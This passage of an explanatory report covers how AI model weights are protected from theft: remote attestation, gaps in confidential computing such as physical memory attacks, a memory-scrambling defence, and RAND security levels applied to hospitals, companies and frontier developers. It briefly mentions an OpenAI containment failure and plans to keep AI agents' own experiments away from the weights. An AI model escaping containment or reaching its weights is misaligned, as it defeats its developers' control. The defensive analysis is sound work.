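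An in-house cluster usually has tenants too. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, who used Claude over the internet for 28 days and then GLM, an open model, on the company's own machines for another 28. GLM ran in a private namespace on a Kubernetes cluster that also did other work. Running the model in-house kept the company's code away from an outside AI provider, but a namespace is a named partition of the cluster and doesn't by itself block traffic from the rest of it. An intruder who takes over one department's chatbot on such a cluster is in much the same position as a hostile tenant on a public platform.

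Companies share accelerators because reserving them costs much more. Counting labour as well as hardware, Peng and colleagues estimate that the in-house model cost 40.1 per cent less than Claude if the project paid only for its share of the accelerators, and 43.8 per cent more if it reserved them. Reserving the hardware made the whole project about 2.4 times as expensive as sharing it. Idle accelerators are expensive anywhere, though the exact figures will differ for others because these come from one developer at Taiwanese prices.

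### How confidential computing releases a model

Before handing over the key to the weights, the owner has to know that the right software is running on genuine hardware. With confidential computing, the hardware provides the evidence in a process called remote attestation, which typically works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, uploads only the encrypted file and keeps the key in a key service of its own.
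2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads, and the accelerator reports on its own state.
3. The protected machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It puts the public key in a report with the fingerprints, and the hardware signs the report using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
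4. The owner's key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software the owner has approved. It also looks for a random number that it sent a moment earlier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the protected machine can decrypt it and load the model.

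An attacker who has taken over the host can delete the encrypted file or shut the service down, but can't read the weights. If an attacker replaces the serving program with an altered one, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service doesn't release the key. This helps protect against tampering through a shared registry, which most of the other arrangements don't prevent.

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), NVIDIA's system encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. It leaves the accelerator's main memory, where the weights spend most of their time, in plaintext because decrypting the weights for every token would slow the model too much. Access rules in the hardware keep other programs out of that memory.

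A protected group can be as big as a rack of accelerators, so a model that spans several racks also needs separate encryption on the links between them. If any machine running the model lacks the group's protection, the guarantee fails for the whole model.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and they think this discourages companies whose customers need fast answers. The delay seems acceptable for many private models, since a ten-second wait for a summary would become eleven or twelve seconds.

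### Where the protection stops

Attestation confirms that the running program is the one the owner approved, but the owner still has to approve a safe one. If an approved inference engine has a function that sends out the weights, as SGLang did, it will pass the check and the function will still work. RAND therefore recommends running only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. Even that may not be enough, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to copy data out, and that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

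An attacker can also compromise a program that was safe when it started. A confidential virtual machine runs a full operating system and accepts requests over a network, so an intruder may get in through a flaw in the operating system or in the software that handles requests. The encryption doesn't protect the weights from an intruder inside the machine. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardware also makes the intrusion harder to detect, because it blocks the outside inspection that cloud security tools normally rely on. Malicious software in the kernel can hide its own processes while it sends the model to the attacker.

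Qu and colleagues built a tool for Arm processors that puts the inspection in a small trusted monitor beneath the virtual machine. The monitor can run inspections at times the host doesn't control, so a dishonest host can't warn the intruder to clean up first. The tool detected Diamorphine, a real piece of hidden malware. But the test ran on simulated Arm hardware, and the design requires changes to the monitor, so an owner renting protected machines today probably can't use it.

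Physical attacks are the other large gap. Academic researchers published two in autumn 2025. Battering RAM defeated Intel's and AMD's protections with a $50 circuit board fitted between the processor and an older type of memory module. TEE.fail was a similar attack on newer DDR5 memory that used less than $1,000 of equipment and recovered the secrets that processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a secret can make an unprotected machine pass the owner's check, and the key service will then send the attacker the key.

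An attack on the processor can also weaken the accelerator's protections. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's protected environment. They add that the commercial products' threat models exclude physical attacks, so the manufacturers don't promise to stop them. RAND had already listed physical protection as a condition for using the technology at SL4.

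These attacks require physical access to the machine. A tenant who escapes from a container over the internet can't install a circuit board, so confidential computing remains a strong defence against the kind of escape Wiz demonstrated. It is much weaker against a dishonest technician or a state that can recruit one.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to protect the plaintext weights in the accelerator's memory without special hardware. Serving programs normally place a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the raw contents can work out where each layer begins. Jain and colleagues' code, about 300 lines long, loads the layers in random order, scatters the model across physical memory and fills the idle connection to the processor with meaningless traffic. The model runs as before because the software keeps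 a map of where everything is.

The team first copied the memory of an unprotected accelerator and tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. The team rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model this way in about eight hours. With scrambling on, it could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scrambling reduced the share of address ranges in unbroken stretches of memory from 91 per cent to 2 per cent.

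The scrambling took about 1.5 to 3 seconds and didn't measurably slow the model if the team repeated it at most once every thousand processing steps. The extra traffic lengthened loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. It also raised the time to copy out 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would delay a thief but not prevent the theft.

The evidence for the other attack, spying on data as it travels to the accelerator, is thinner. Jain and colleagues had no spying hardware, so they recorded the transfers in software to imitate what a device would have captured. They tested a small network of a type used for images, which sorts inputs into two classes. Scrambling cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Nobody has shown this for a large language model.

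A thief might also do better than trial and error if the stolen model is a tuned version of a public one. Many of its pieces should still resemble the original, so the thief could match them one at a time. The paper doesn't test this. More importantly for shared hosting, the design assumes the machine serving the model is uncompromised. An intruder with root on that machine can read the map, and several of the recorded escapes gave that level of access. *CloakLM* may be a useful extra protection against someone tapping the hardware, but it offers little against a tenant escape.

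### An adapter trained on patient records

Suppose a hospital has tuned an open model on its patients' notes and owns the resulting 100 MB adapter. The adapter may reveal parts of the notes, which stay sensitive for decades. It is also too small for an egress limit to protect. The likely attackers include extortion gangs and the hospital's own staff, both of which SL3 is meant to stop.

The hospital should run the model in a confidential virtual machine on dedicated hardware at a large cloud provider, in an account used for nothing else. It should encrypt the adapter before upload and set its key service to release the key only to the approved program. A model that fits on one accelerator avoids the difficulty of protecting several racks, and a delay of 10 to 20 per cent hardly matters for summarising notes.

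A hospital whose adapter was trained on patient data should avoid services that load many customers' adapters beside one shared model. The hospital's own cluster is a reasonable alternative only if it has staff to monitor it and if the billing system and the research department can't reach the model. Under any arrangement, removing names and other identifying details from the data before training reduces what a thief could learn. If the adapter contained no patient data, for example because the hospital had trained it on published guidelines, an ordinary shared platform would probably be adequate.

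### A company's main proprietary model

A company whose product depends on a model it trained itself, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, also needs SL3. A competitor or criminal group might want the model, and a departing engineer could try to take it. Because the model loses value as better ones appear, delaying a thief is worth more to the company than to the hospital.

Most such companies are best served by renting whole machines from a large cloud provider and running the serving software themselves, in an account separate from the rest of the business. Customers should be able to send only text, and none of it should run as code. The company can then add the inexpensive measures: a virtual machine around the serving program, a separate identity for each program, and permission to copy the weights file for very few people. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly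 protected server and raising an alarm if anybody opens it, though many experts doubt that such traps work. Confidential computing is worth adding if the cloud offers it for the accelerators the company needs.

A start-up with ten engineers can't staff the security team that SL3 requires, but it can realistically aim for SL2 plus the SL3 rule about dedicated machines. If it can't afford to let dedicated accelerators sit idle, a managed platform is defensible for a model it expects to replace within months, as long as the provider gives each tenant a virtual machine and can explain who holds credentials for the stored weights. The start-up should then treat theft as a possible business loss and budget for it.

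Moving everything in-house makes sense for a company that already runs a well-guarded data centre. A company without one would escape a provider's known weaknesses but take on weaknesses in its own setup that it hasn't yet found.

### A frontier model

A frontier model is a target for states, so its developer needs at least SL4. SL4 rules out sharing machines with other organisations, and RAND suspects that a cloud provider's standard service can't meet it. The developer would need its own room and specially built connections to the outside.

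The limit on outgoing data is hard to combine with a public service. RAND gives the example of a hardware cap that lets out no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year, though it thinks the right figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that would be 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, enough for some 400 tokens of uncompressed text a second. A popular service sends far more, so its developer has to accept a looser cap, compress answers heavily or restrict the model to a small number of users.

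Developers don't appear to have reached SL4. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4 and some much lower. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), puts them broadly at SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic had some SL4 measures, such as running only approved programs, but enforced its bandwidth limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

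Both figures are informed guesses. Thiergart said that companies don't publish this information, and the essay gives no source for its SL3 figure. The essay also appears to predate OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026. A less favorable, undated assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, accepts as credible Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2, and rejects xAI's assurance that it could stop a motivated non-state thief.

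For a model that can automate AI research, the SL5 Task Force calls for still more protection. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested, signed code. Anything larger than its data cap has to leave on encrypted disks. Experiments that AI models run themselves take place outside the enclaves, which would keep code like that of OpenAI's agents away from the weights.

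The draft covers training and internal use, but not serving the public. RAND sketched a tamper-proof device that could process customers' queries without releasing the weights, but knew of nobody who had built one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Until such devices exist, a frontier developer should separate the models it sells from those whose theft would do the most harm. The models it sells can run on dedicated machines in the developer's own rooms, with confidential computing as one of several layers of protection and customers' code on other machines. If another cloud company wants to sell the model, the developer should prefer to serve the requests from its own infrastructure, as Anthropic did when Claude launched on Microsoft Foundry, because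 handing over a copy means trusting another company to protect it. The strongest unreleased models should be kept behind stricter barriers, away from any customer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a similar division, partly because companies keep internal versions without safeguards, which would be more dangerous if stolen than the models on sale.
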